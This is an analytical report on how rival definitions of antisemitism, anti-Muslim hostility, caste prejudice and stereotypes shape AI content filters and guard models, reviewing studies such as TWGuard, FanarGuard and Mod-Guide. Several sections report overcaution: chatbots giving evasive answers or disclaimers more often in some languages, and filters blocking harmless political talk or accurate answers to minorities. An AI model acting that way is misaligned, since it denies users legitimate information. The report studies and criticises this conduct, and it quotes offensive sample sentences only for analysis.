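All three definitions agree on conspiracy theories and on blaming Jews collectively for Israel's actions, but they disagree on Israel's legitimacy, double standards and comparisons with the Nazis.

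The dispute about legitimacy depends largely on what "self-determination" means. All three texts treat denying it, in at least some form, as antisemitic, but they disagree about what it includes. Penslar argues that IHRA's example equates self-determination with having a state, whereas the other two definitions leave room for a shared state in which Jews keep their collective rights. INSS describes Nexus as protecting a right to "sovereign" self-determination, but the Nexus text refers to "any form" of it. A language model with one of these texts in its prompt would also have to interpret the term, and the operator might never notice how it did so.

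IHRA's text can also support opposite decisions about the same post. It exempts criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country", and people do call other countries racist. Penslar therefore asks why the same accusation should be antisemitic when it concerns Israel. Defenders could answer that IHRA's example is about calling a country's existence racist, which differs from calling its policies racist.

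The two definitions of antisemitism differ most in what they assume about a statement when its context is unknown. The examples from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) suggest that a statement is suspicious unless its context shows otherwise. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, several of the same statements are acceptable unless the context shows hostility to Jews. A person who checks the author's other posts may reach the same verdict under either definition, but a detector that has only the text will tend to apply its definition's assumption.

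Sometimes the missing context is where the words appear. INSS points out that the slogan "Free Gaza" is not antisemitic in itself, but painting it on a synagogue is, because the painter holds local Jews responsible for Israel. A system that receives only the slogan cannot distinguish the two cases.

The definitions can also differ on subjects other than Israel, such as the friendly stereotype in the post about the Jewish accountant, and none of the three settles whether to flag it. The Jerusalem Declaration offers some basis for flagging the post, because it lists the claim that all Jews are wealthy as antisemitic even though wealth is not a fault. IHRA's closest example concerns stereotypical "allegations", a word that does not normally describe compliments, and Nexus emphasises negative beliefs.

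### Why detectors mostly use the IHRA definition

Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, adopted the IHRA definition partly because they considered the Jerusalem Declaration difficult to apply to large collections of text. In their view, many of the Declaration's distinctions depend on context and intention, which a post usually doesn't reveal. This choice is sensible for a research project, but it favours definitions that a machine can apply over ones that may describe antisemitism better. The IHRA definition also includes an instruction to consider context, so ignoring context departs from that definition too.

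In one study, researchers divided antisemitism into 26 categories and used language models to label 125,718 German posts from Facebook and Telegram, written in the three months before and after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. To test the models, a graduate student specialising in antisemitism labelled 803 posts. A second student labelled about half of them, and the two agreed well on whether a post was antisemitic (kappa = 0.72). They agreed less on the type of antisemitism, with kappa above 0.4 for only 16 of the 26 categories, though some of these had very few examples.

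The study found a clear rise in antisemitism on both platforms after the attack. On Telegram, most of it was old stereotypes about power and conspiracies, which any of the three definitions would cover. On Facebook, it was most common in posts about an alleged genocide by Israel in Gaza. The Facebook result is therefore more likely to change under another definition.

A definition's original use also matters. According to Penslar, lead author Kenneth Stern has explained that he and his colleagues drafted what became the IHRA definition to collect data, not to restrict speech. A researcher counting incidents can include doubtful cases and still get a useful trend, but a platform that includes them deletes people's posts.

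### What happens when a definition goes into a prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested whether giving language models the IHRA definition helps them apply it. The study used eight open models and 11,315 tweets, 17% of which annotators had labelled antisemitic under IHRA. The models received no definition, IHRA's core definition, or the core definition with its eleven examples.

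The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of antisemitic posts that a detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flagged every tweet in this dataset would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.17, which gives an F1 of about 0.29.

Adding the core definition left most models' performance the same or slightly worse. Adding the examples helped most models but hurt two, Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. A longer prompt that took the models through five steps worked better. Its best result was an F1 of 0.66, which Llama 70B reached when the researchers ran it 30 times on each tweet and took a majority vote. A detector that found every antisemitic tweet would get about the same F1 if half of its flags were wrong.

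The researchers then removed the five steps one at a time. The most useful steps were looking for sarcasm and criticism, checking whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and considering the author's attitude to Jews. Removing the step of comparing the tweet with the IHRA definition seemed to improve most models' results. Most of the benefit evidently came from advice on how to read a tweet, which would be useful under any of the three definitions.

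In a side test, Patel and colleagues asked the eight models to define antisemitism, and five referred to IHRA. A platform that leaves the definition out of its prompt may still be using IHRA's, because the model learned it in training.

The models' shared mistakes show that the problem extends beyond definitions. Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. About a quarter were quotations or news reports. All the models flagged a tweet stating that weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, which the annotators had considered criticism of Israel. They also flagged a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández because his nickname resembles a slur. Some errors occurred because the annotators could see images, links and replies that the models did not receive.

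The annotators did not always accept the definition they had to apply. *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023), which describes an earlier version of this dataset, explains that they had to label a tweet "not antisemitic" if no part of IHRA's text applied to it, even if they considered it antisemitic. They could then tick a box to record that they disagreed with the definition. This separates disagreement with the definition from disagreement about whether a tweet meets it, which most datasets mix together. The paper also shows that IHRA's definition is not always the broadest, since most of the new distortions of the Holocaust that spread during the Covid pandemic fell outside it.

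In *You Frame It*, Soemer and Mihaljević (2026) tested whether more detailed descriptions of antisemitism help language models identify it. They gave four models descriptions ranging from a plain definition to detailed taxonomies, and compared the results with experts' labels on two datasets. The taxonomies substantially raised recall but lowered precision. Adding much longer background material brought no further improvement.

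Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are antisemitic, and a model given a short definition flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Given a taxonomy, it flags 130, 80 of them correctly. It would find 20 more antisemitic posts, but its mistaken flags would rise from 20 to 50. Mistaken flags probably increase because a harmless post could match any of the added categories. Soemer and Mihaljević also found that the models relied on individual words and cited too many concepts in their explanations, which fits this account. A policy writer who adds categories to make a rule more precise may therefore lower the threshold for flagging posts.

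Newer models do better on some tests. Wiedemann and Wehrend measured an F1 of 0.83 for Gemma 4 31B, and Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are based on different posts and annotators, so they don't show how much of the gain over 0.66 is due to the models. Wiedemann and Wehrend also gave the models the name of each post's author to help them recognise, for example, a Jewish newspaper reporting on antisemitism. They write that this drastically reduced false positives, but Gemma 4 31B's precision was 0.87 without the names and 0.86 with them.

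No published study appears to have labelled the same posts under two or more of the rival definitions, so nobody knows how many verdicts would change with the definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) deliberately avoided the question. It used a database of incidents at American universities, keeping the types that both IHRA and the Jerusalem Declaration treat as antisemitic and leaving out incidents recorded only as denying Jews self-determination, demonising Israel or supporting a boycott. A model's score on the remaining 4,410 fairly uncontroversial cases does not show how it would handle the disputed ones.

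### "Islamophobia" or "anti-Muslim hostility"

The British dispute over anti-Muslim prejudice concerns the name as well as the definition. In 2018 a cross-party group of members of parliament defined Islamophobia as "a type of racism that targets expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". Supporters of this definition wanted it to cover discrimination by institutions and hostility to things like headscarves and mosques. Critics feared that a word meaning fear of Islam would make it harder to criticise the religion.

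The government chose a different term, "anti-Muslim hostility", and published a definition of it for England in March 2026. The definition appears in guidance from the communities ministry, MHCLG's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility* (2026), and is not legally binding. It covers "intentionally engaging in, assisting or encouraging criminal acts" against Muslims, as Humanists UK (2026) quotes it, and also prejudicial stereotyping. A further clause, which Gohir reproduces, covers unlawful discrimination that is "intended to disadvantage Muslims in public and economic life". The definition also includes people whom an attacker wrongly takes for Muslims, so a Sikh man can be a victim of anti-Muslim hostility.

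Humanists UK welcomed the definition for restricting speech that harms people while protecting criticism of Islam. Cranmer (2026) records in *Tackling hate and discrimination* that ministers denied they were bringing back blasphemy laws "by the back door".

Critics object to the definition for opposing reasons. MEND's *Government's Anti-Muslim Hostility Definition Must Lead to Real Change* (2026), a statement by a Muslim campaign group, calls the definition watered down and prefers the term "Islamophobia" because it captures structural discrimination. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2026), by the sociologist Nasar Meer, makes a similar criticism but welcomes official recognition and the protection for criticism of Islam. By contrast, *Labour accused of appeasing 'sectarian voting bloc'* (McDonald, 2026) quotes a member of the House of Lords who warned that Islamist extremists would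 use the definition to deflect scrutiny.

The choice of definition can affect whether a detector flags the post "Nobody in a headscarf should be teaching children." Under the 2018 definition, a detector could flag it because a headscarf is an expression of Muslimness. Under the government's definition, the post might count as prejudicial stereotyping or as encouraging unlawful discrimination, but a defender could call it an opinion about religious dress. Two of the government's clauses also depend on intention, which a detector can't observe.

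Britain has also adopted the IHRA definition, whose core does not require a crime or an intention. A platform that put both official texts into a prompt could therefore require more evidence of hostility to Muslims than of hostility to Jews, even if nobody intended that difference.

The government's definition has had limited influence so far. For *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, Jeraj (2026) asked the ten councils and ten health service trusts in the most heavily Muslim areas whether they used it. One council and three trusts did, and two other councils used different definitions of Islamophobia. In September the government had still not appointed the adviser who was supposed to oversee the introduction of its definition. *UK leader Burnham promises to fight anti-Muslim hatred after 'decade of division'* (Shehadi, 2026) reported that the new prime minister,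 Andy Burnham, met Muslim community leaders in late October and promised to fight anti-Muslim hatred. In November Zeteo's *Hate In the UK* (2026) was still criticising the government for refusing to accept the 2018 definition.

### One word, one rule: "shaheed"

A rule can also go wrong by giving a religious word a single meaning. "Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific that people often translate as "martyr", and speakers of Urdu, Persian and many other languages use it too. People can use it to glorify a suicide bomber, but they also use it for soldiers, civilians killed in air raids, and victims of accidents and natural disasters. In Islamic tradition, a person who drowns or a woman who dies in childbirth can be a shaheed.

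For years, Meta treated "shaheed" as praise whenever a post applied the word to somebody on its list of dangerous people and organisations. The rule covered only posts about those on the list, but it had no exception for a journalist quoting mourners at a militant's funeral, or for a relative using the customary term for the dead. Meta removed more content over this word than over any other word or phrase on its platforms.

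Meta reviewed the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. In a March 2024 opinion, the Board concluded that, under human rights standards, the blanket ban disproportionately restricted free expression. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence. The signs it listed were an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon or of support for doing so, and a reference to an attack that Meta had designated as terrorist or similarly violent.

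Meta agreed in July 2024 to end the blanket ban and adopt this approach. Meta said its own early assessment showed that the new rule still caught the most harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately. The rule should spare many obituaries and news reports, but it still relies on visible signs instead of meaning. A news photo of a militant holding a rifle contains one of these signs even if the article condemns him, so moderators must also recognise reporting and condemnation.

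### Caste

Caste is a system of hereditary groups, ranked by status and traditionally linked to occupation and marriage. Its best-known justifications come from Hindu texts, but caste discrimination also occurs among South Asian Christians, Muslims and Sikhs, and emigrants have taken it to other countries. A Christian from a Dalit family, at the bottom of the hierarchy, may face contempt from other Christians. A detector that flags only attacks on people for their religion would miss this contempt because the attacker and the target have the same religion.

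Indian law has the same gap. The government's list of Scheduled Castes, which gives Dalits access to quotas and special legal protection, originally covered only Hindus. Parliament added Sikhs in 1956 and Buddhists in 1990, but not Christians or Muslims. A 1989 law makes it a crime to abuse a member of a Scheduled Caste by caste name in public. A Dalit who is officially Christian cannot rely on that law when subjected to the same abuse.

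Many lists of harms leave caste out, including those in the first version of Llama Guard and in the HateCheck test cases. HateCheck's list broadly follows British, American and European law, where caste rarely appears by name. The British government decided in 2018 not to add caste to its equality law and to rely instead on the existing ban on discrimination based on ethnic origin.

Adding the word to a list only partly solves the problem, because people often express caste prejudice without naming a caste. "You can tell from her surname how she got into medical school" implies that a Dalit woman owes her place to a quota. The sentence contains no slur or group name, and a reader who doesn't know what the surname signifies would find nothing wrong with it. Annotators from outside South Asia would probably label it harmless, and so would a detector trained on their labels.

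Some Hindu organisations in the United States oppose laws that name caste, arguing that they single out Hindus and encourage the stereotype that all Hindus are casteist. Supporters reply that a rule against caste discrimination protects people of every religion, including Hindus. A moderation policy faces the same objection when one group sees a rule as protection from prejudice and another sees it as prejudice against its religion.

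People sometimes destroy a sacred text to protest the way it treats them. On December 25, 1927, the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar and his followers publicly burned a copy of the *Manusmriti*, an ancient Hindu text that sets out caste duties, and many Dalits still commemorate the event every year. A detector told to flag the destruction of sacred texts would flag a photo of this protest.

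## What happens when one culture's norms are built into a filter?

A filter built around one culture's norms can catch local insults that general filters miss, but it can also block things that minorities within that culture believe or need to know. Developers have mostly built such filters for chatbots, where the blocked text is often the answer to a user's question.

### What general filters get wrong

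A general filter can fail in a new place because its training data lacked the local slang or because its standards come from somewhere else, and both problems occur in Taiwan.

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested several guard models on 665 questions that people had put to a Taiwanese chatbot or posted on PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe questions. About 69% of the missed questions were phrased as casual gossip, a common style on PTT. One was literally a request for information about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out, now that they can marry.

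Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, wrongly flagged 21 harmless texts, 18 of them about politics. One asked a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. That is ordinary political talk in Taiwan but sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places, so the likely cause is a difference in standards.

Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 local examples. The resulting model, TWGuard, detected 94% of the unsafe texts, compared with 56% for the original, and F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965. A version trained on 1,078 examples reached an F1 of 0.956, so local adaptation can work with little data.

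These scores probably overstate TWGuard's performance, because the test texts came from the same sources and annotators as the training texts. TWGuard is also less local than it seems, because Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service selected the texts that people would label, and the researchers drew their harmless examples from texts those tools had given low scores. A Taiwanese insult that both American tools missed could therefore have entered the data as harmless. The categories of harm came from Llama Guard. TWGuard is good evidence that a filter can learn local language, but it provides little evidence about local norms.

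*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan et al., 2026) adapted HateCheck's test sentences to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3 scored an F1 of 80 to 89 out of 100, depending on the language, while one smaller open model scored only 54 in Tagalog. Models did worst on sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and they also did poorly on negation. Detectors make such mistakes in English too, so a failure in Thai or Tagalog isn't always caused by cultural differences.

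Not all general filters get worse outside English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 50.2 in English and 37.6 in the fully localised version. PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages, rose from 58.3 to 60.9.

### Unequal treatment that nobody chose

Chatbots also treat languages differently when no one has set out to make them follow local norms. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues), presented at a security conference in February 2026, tested how 15 language models responded to sensitive statements in 13 languages, sent through connections in 12 countries. The researchers collected more than 700,000 replies and counted both refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasive answers or long disclaimers.

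The models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that models trained on little Zulu text respond more cautiously in Zulu. If so, Zulu speakers get more evasive answers for a reason unrelated to what they find offensive.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. The Russian connection had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but the mix of models may explain this. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable in Russia, including GPT-4.1, which moderated least, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated most, was available. Comparing a single model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies about German politics when the request came from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil.

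The overall level of moderation depends heavily on the definition. The researchers' own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while the two commercial models used as judges found it in 16% and 17%. Only the researchers' classifier counted a reply that disagreed with the statement that gay people are a burden on society, though many people would call that reply an answer rather than moderation.

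### How FanarGuard works

FanarGuard scores how well a chatbot's answer fits Arab norms. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) use the example "Is it OK to eat frog meat?" A chatbot might reply that frog meat is generally safe and a delicacy. An ordinary safety filter would pass this answer, even though the answer conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

The researchers, who work at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, started with answers that users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, had flagged as violating Arab norms. The researchers sorted these into themes such as family, gender roles and religion, then added topics for broader coverage. The final list includes polygamy, male guardianship, inheritance, halal food, apostasy and homosexuality.

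Language models then wrote 22,264 questions on these topics, some in the style of an advice column. About half were written in a second round and modelled on earlier questions that had received the worst-fitting answers. To get contrasting answers, the researchers told models either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values or to reflect Western liberal ones, including gender equality and social inclusion.

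A panel of language models made by Alibaba, Google and Cohere scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and, separately, for cultural fit. The researchers averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but used the lowest score for cultural fit, so a single judge could determine the result. If four judges gave an answer 5, 5, 4 and 2 for cultural fit, its score would be 2 rather than the average of 4.

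Finally, the researchers trained small models to predict both scores. Whoever deploys FanarGuard can set a threshold for each, so a school in Qatar could block the frog answer and a French cookery site could allow it. But the scores are not fully separate, because the researchers also told the judges to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring harmlessness. A customer who ignores the cultural score therefore still applies some of these norms.

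### Matching three raters

Fatehkia and colleagues tested FanarGuard on 1,448 answers to 1,008 questions, most of them from user complaints. Three people rated how well each answer fitted Arab culture on a five-point scale. The table gives the mean error in points and the intraclass correlation, which measures how well two sets of ratings agree (1 is perfect).

| Compared with the human ratings | Mean error | Intraclass correlation |
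|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| FanarGuard, largest version | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, given only instructions | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Average of the four judge models | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that FanarGuard agrees with people more closely than people agree with one another. The mean error is slightly lower between FanarGuard and people than among people, but people's scores correlate more strongly with one another than with FanarGuard's.

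The two errors also measure different things. The researchers compared each person with the average of the other two, but compared FanarGuard with the average of all three. An average of three ratings is steadier than an average of two, which makes it an easier target. If the raters' deviations are independent and equally large, a fourth person's expected error against the average of three would be:

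0.80 × √((1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2)) ≈ 0.75

By this estimate, FanarGuard is slightly worse than one more human rater. A filter that always predicted the raters' shared view would have an error of about 0.38, all of it from noise in the average of the three ratings. Matching the figure of 0.80 is therefore well short of the best possible result.

The table also shows that Qwen2.5-72B did almost as well without special training. FanarGuard's advantage over the best judge is mainly that it is smaller, with about 4 billion parameters instead of 72 billion.

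Even a perfect match would show only that the filter had learned the views of these three raters. Two were in Egypt and one was in Sudan, and all three had doctorates in the social sciences. Nobody represented the Gulf, the Levant or the Maghreb. If all three gave a low score to an answer saying that a woman may travel without her husband's permission, a filter that gave the same score would have zero error, whatever women in Beirut or Tunis thought. Adding more answers to the test would not help, because the same three people would rate them.

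The questions are also slanted, because people who complain about an answer leave a record, while people who found the same answer useful usually don't. A filter trained on topics drawn from complaints is likely to be most sensitive to whatever offends the users who complain.

### Differences within Arab societies

Fatehkia and colleagues looked for norms that are widely recognised in Arab societies and contrast sharply with Western ones. They state that they did not try to model differences between Arab communities. This approach makes the task manageable, but Arabs often disagree with one another on the subjects where Arab and Western norms differ most. Tunisia banned polygamy in 1956, while most Arab countries allow it. Even the frog example is disputed, since the Maliki school of Islamic law, which predominates in North Africa, has traditionally permitted eating frogs. In the ratings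 from 21 countries, people in the Arab countries agreed with one another about offensive comments only slightly more than they would have by chance.

The scoring instructions list gender roles and modesty among the norms that answers should respect. An answer that promotes views in conflict with core cultural or religious values gets a 1. One that balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3, and one that upholds family, religious and social values gets a 5. Suppose a Jordanian woman asks whether daughters should inherit as much as sons. An even-handed answer would get a 3, while a defence of the traditional rule, under which a son receives twice a daughter's share, could get a 5. The filter would then favour one side on a question that Arabs themselves disagree about.

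One theme on the list, "identity and minority representation", has three topics: Muslim migration to the West, Sharia law in non-Muslim countries, and apostasy. The first two concern Muslims living among non-Muslims, and none of the three names a minority in the Arab world, such as Copts, Kurds or Amazigh. People who have left Islam come up only as a sensitive subject. The instructions for writing well-fitting answers mention Christian and Jewish principles, but those for scoring cultural fit mention only Islam.

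### The case for local norms and the main objection

The best argument for local filters is that imported filters also enforce a culture's norms. A chatbot operator in Qatar who uses an American filter enforces norms that Qataris had no part in choosing. Chu and colleagues want regional communities to set their own standards instead of accepting "boundaries imposed by dominant languages". Fatehkia and colleagues write that users may feel insulted by an answer that violates their norms and stop trusting the chatbot.

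Critics can reply that "local norms" usually means the majority's norms. A gay teenager in Cairo who asks a chatbot whether homosexuality is an illness may have nobody else to ask. If a filter blocks an accurate answer because the answer conflicts with local norms, the teenager loses the information. The people who would have been offended gain little, because they would never have seen the private conversation.

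FanarGuard's test gives some reason for this worry. Fatehkia and colleagues examined 17 answers on which the raters disagreed most. Three were replies to factual questions on sensitive topics, such as the rules on LGBTQ people in Western countries. The researchers suspect that some raters were uncomfortable judging these replies, which suggests that discomfort with a subject can lower the score of a correct answer.

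Defenders of local filters have several possible answers:

- **General filters fail minorities too.** Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, describe a prompt that assumed everyone in Indonesia is Muslim. ShieldGemma let it through, although Indonesia has millions of Christians and Hindus. The team built a filter for Southeast Asia partly to catch such cases. TWGuard likewise flagged the question about gay people dying out that Llama Guard had passed. Local knowledge can protect minorities if the people who write the policy want it to.
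- **Operators can adjust the threshold.** This helps only if the operator cares about the minority, because the teenager in Cairo cannot change the setting. A single cultural score also mixes very different things. An insult to the Prophet and an argument for equal inheritance could both score 1, and no threshold would then block the first and allow the second.
- **Developers can rely on law instead of culture.** *BabelSafe* (2026) bases its safety categories on regional AI regulations, and Ng and colleagues had local experts consult national laws to choose the protected groups. Laws are public, so people can see and challenge them. But they also have gaps. In Ng and colleagues' table, people with HIV are a protected group in the Philippines and Vietnam but not in Thailand, and disabled people are protected everywhere except Indonesia, although the paper's text says that all six countries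 include them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws lag behind the groups that are vulnerable today.

Developers could also separate local language from local morals by training a filter on regional slang but giving it a policy that protects minorities from the majority. TWGuard comes close, though it uses Meta's policy, which no Taiwanese minority helped to write.

### Mod-Guide and two minorities in Bangladesh

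*Mod-Guide* (Das, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) started from minorities' complaints about the majority in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. Over a month in late 2024, 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma (an Indigenous and mostly Buddhist people) shared posts that hurt them but that the majority tended to consider harmless. They explained why the posts hurt them, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives. This produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group.

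Mod-Guide uses this collection through retrieval-augmented generation. When someone enters a post, the software searches the collection for the most similar passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then assesses the post in one of five roles, such as teacher, mediator or judge. In most roles it explains the problem and suggests a rewording, but as judge, it decides whether the post should stay up.

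Das and colleagues mention that members of Bangladesh's ethnic minorities eat frog and pork, which many in the Muslim majority consider wrong. A Bangladeshi filter built like FanarGuard might block a friendly answer about frog recipes, whereas Mod-Guide might flag a post that mocks people who eat frogs.

In one example, a post told people who wanted the army to leave "the hills" that they didn't know how little they knew. The hills are the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most Chakma live and where Indigenous people have suffered displacement and violence. On its own, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post. When given the added passages, it called the post dismissive and suggested an invitation to discuss the matter. An Indigenous rights advocate preferred the second response. But a supporter of the army's presence could object that the post is a rude political opinion, much like the political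 texts that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged in Taiwan. Das and colleagues' definition of insensitive speech covers anything that disregards or trivialises a minority's values, which could include much ordinary disagreement.

### How Das and colleagues evaluated Mod-Guide

The evaluation had three parts, and none measured accuracy on new posts.

Das and colleagues first compared GPT-4's responses with and without the added passages and found a highly significant difference. This shows that the passages changed the responses, as almost any addition to a prompt would, but not that the responses were better.

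Two experts, one from each community, then assessed the responses to ten randomly chosen posts. The Hindu expert found most of the information somewhat correct in both versions but considered GPT-4's own answers shallow. One post used an offensive term for Indigenous people and a vulgar expression about Indigenous women, and both versions, including the one with added passages, missed the abuse of the women.

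In the third part, 15 people from majority and minority groups chose the most useful of the five roles' responses. Their choices were related to ethnicity (p = 0.0104, meaning chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 1% of the time) but not detectably to religion (p = 0.596). With so few participants, the test could have missed a relationship with religion. The participants compared roles, so their choices don't show whether the minorities' explanations made the responses more useful.

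The test posts came from the same collection that the software searched, so GPT-4 could receive the participants' explanation of the post it was judging. The collection contained no harmless posts, so the test could not measure how often Mod-Guide would flag one.

Minority communities also contain minority views. The Hindu expert pointed out that a few schools of Hinduism reject the use of idols in worship, while most of the participants' explanations of idols defended it. A Hindu reformer who criticised idols might therefore be told to respect Hindu beliefs. Das and colleagues recruited mostly Hindus from disadvantaged castes, partly to keep upper-caste views from dominating, but they warn that their collection of explanations could still make each community seem more uniform than it is. They want communities to be able to contest and revise it. This is easier with a searchable collection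 than with a trained model because removing an explanation doesn't require retraining.

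## Why are stereotypes hard to label consistently?

Stereotypes are hard to label consistently because researchers define the word differently and because much of what an annotator needs to know isn't in the text. An annotator can usually recognize an insult from the text alone, but whether "Finns hate small talk" is a stereotype depends on what the writer meant, how many people believe it and, under some definitions, whether it is true or does harm.

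### Must a stereotype be false, negative, widely shared or harmful?

Scholars define stereotypes differently, and the choice of definition changes what an annotator should flag. The American writer Walter Lippmann brought the term into social science in 1922, when he described stereotypes as "pictures in our heads". *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) compares several definitions proposed since. The psychologist Susan Fiske defines stereotypes as mental structures that contain knowledge, beliefs and expectations about social groups. Her definition doesn't require a stereotype to be false, negative, widely shared or harmful, but other scholars add one or more of these conditions.

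The most disputed part of the definition is whether a stereotype must be false. The philosopher Lawrence Blum, in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), treats stereotypes as false or misleading by definition. Erin Beeghly, in *What Is a Stereotype? What Is Stereotyping?* (2015), prefers a neutral definition that allows stereotypes to be true and leaves open whether using them is wrong. Annotators would struggle to apply Blum's condition because sentences like "Finns hate small talk" don't specify how many Finns. If 60% of Finns and 40% of other Europeans disliked small talk, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the sentence was true or an exaggeration.

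Knowing whether an association is true also doesn't always show whether it is a stereotype. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) points out that texts associate women with both breast cancer and nursing, but that only the link with nursing is a common stereotype. Both associations have a basis in statistics.

Many researchers accept that a stereotype can be positive. The psychologist Gordon Allport allowed for favourable stereotypes in 1954, and *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) argues that favourable generalisations can still essentialise a group by treating a trait as part of the group's nature. Jha and colleagues don't consider it offensive in itself to call Asians hard-working, but it becomes a problem when people use it to rank Asians against other groups. It also exists alongside the stereotype that Asians are socially awkward.

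Requiring a stereotype to be widely shared excludes beliefs that few people hold. For example, "Left-handed plumbers are liars" is an unfair generalisation, but hardly anyone believes it. The psychologists Richard Ashmore and Frances Del Boca would still call it a stereotype, because they use that word for one person's beliefs about a group and "cultural stereotype" for beliefs that many people share. An annotator who must decide whether a belief is widely shared needs to know what other people think, and can't learn that from the text alone.

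Harm is even harder to find in a text. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that stereotypes help to sustain oppression, but a single sentence seldom shows what effect it will have. Experiments on these effects have also produced conflicting results. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which women did worse on a difficult mathematics test when researchers drew attention to gender differences. Paulette Flore and colleagues found no such effect among about 2,000 Dutch pupils in 2018. Specialists haven't settled whether even a well-known stereotype lowers test scores, so an annotator with a few seconds per post can only guess at the harm it might do.

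### Warmth and competence

In 2002 Fiske and three colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, which places groups on two scales. Warmth covers friendliness and trustworthiness, and competence covers ability. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, summarise where Americans tend to place various groups:

| | Seen as competent | Seen as less competent |
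|---|---|---|
| **Seen as warm** | Christians, heterosexual people | Elderly people, disabled people |
| **Seen as cold** | Asian people, rich people | Homeless people, Arabs, low-income Black people |

The model helps explain how a compliment can express a prejudice. People often see a group as high in either warmth or competence and low in the other, so praising one may bring the other to mind. The post about the Jewish accountant praises competence. Davani and colleagues say that people stereotype Jews as competent but cold, and antisemitic writing links their supposed skill with money to greed. One annotator may label the compliment, while another labels the whole stereotype it belongs to. Patronising praise of disabled people, by contrast, expresses warmth while implying low competence.

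The two scales don't cover every stereotype. A later model by Alex Koch and colleagues adds beliefs, because people also judge a group by whether it shares their values. Xu and colleagues, who studied what AI agents write about humans, used four dimensions: morality, friendliness, competence and autonomy. More than half of the sentences labelled as stereotypes in their data fitted none of the four. One example, "Humans miss people when they are gone", generalises about a group without judging it good or bad, and many readers would not call it a stereotype.

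### Five decisions about one sentence

Suppose an annotator has to label this harmless post: "My Finnish neighbour says Finns hate small talk, and he certainly does." Even with a definition to follow, the annotator must make at least five decisions.

| Decision | Reason to flag the post | Reason to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim about a group or one person? | "Finns hate small talk" is about a whole nation | The writer vouches only for the neighbour |
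| Does the writer state the claim or report it? | "He certainly does" supports the claim | The claim is the neighbour's |
| Is it praise or an insult? | It makes Finns sound unfriendly | It makes them sound sincere |
| Is the annotator recognising a stereotype or endorsing it? | The annotator knows the idea as a cliché | The annotator believes it and takes it for a fact |
| Where do people hold this belief? | It is a familiar joke in northern Europe | An annotator in Peru may never have heard it |

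Two careful annotators could follow different columns without misreading a word. If they agreed on each of the five decisions 90% of the time, and the decisions were independent, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Their final labels would match more often, because annotators can reach the same label for different reasons.

Guidelines can settle some of these questions in advance. Xu and colleagues gave a language model detailed instructions for labelling stereotypes about humans. The instructions exclude one-off events and stereotypes that the writer reports but rejects. They don't fully settle how to label the post about Finns, because its writer neither rejects the neighbour's claim nor clearly extends it beyond him.

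Jha and colleagues dealt with the fourth decision by asking annotators whether an opinion was common in society and stressing that they were not asking whether the annotators agreed with it. The question "Is this a stereotype?" could mean either. For example, a Finn who hates small talk, and whose friends do too, might say that "Finns hate small talk" is not a stereotype because it is true.

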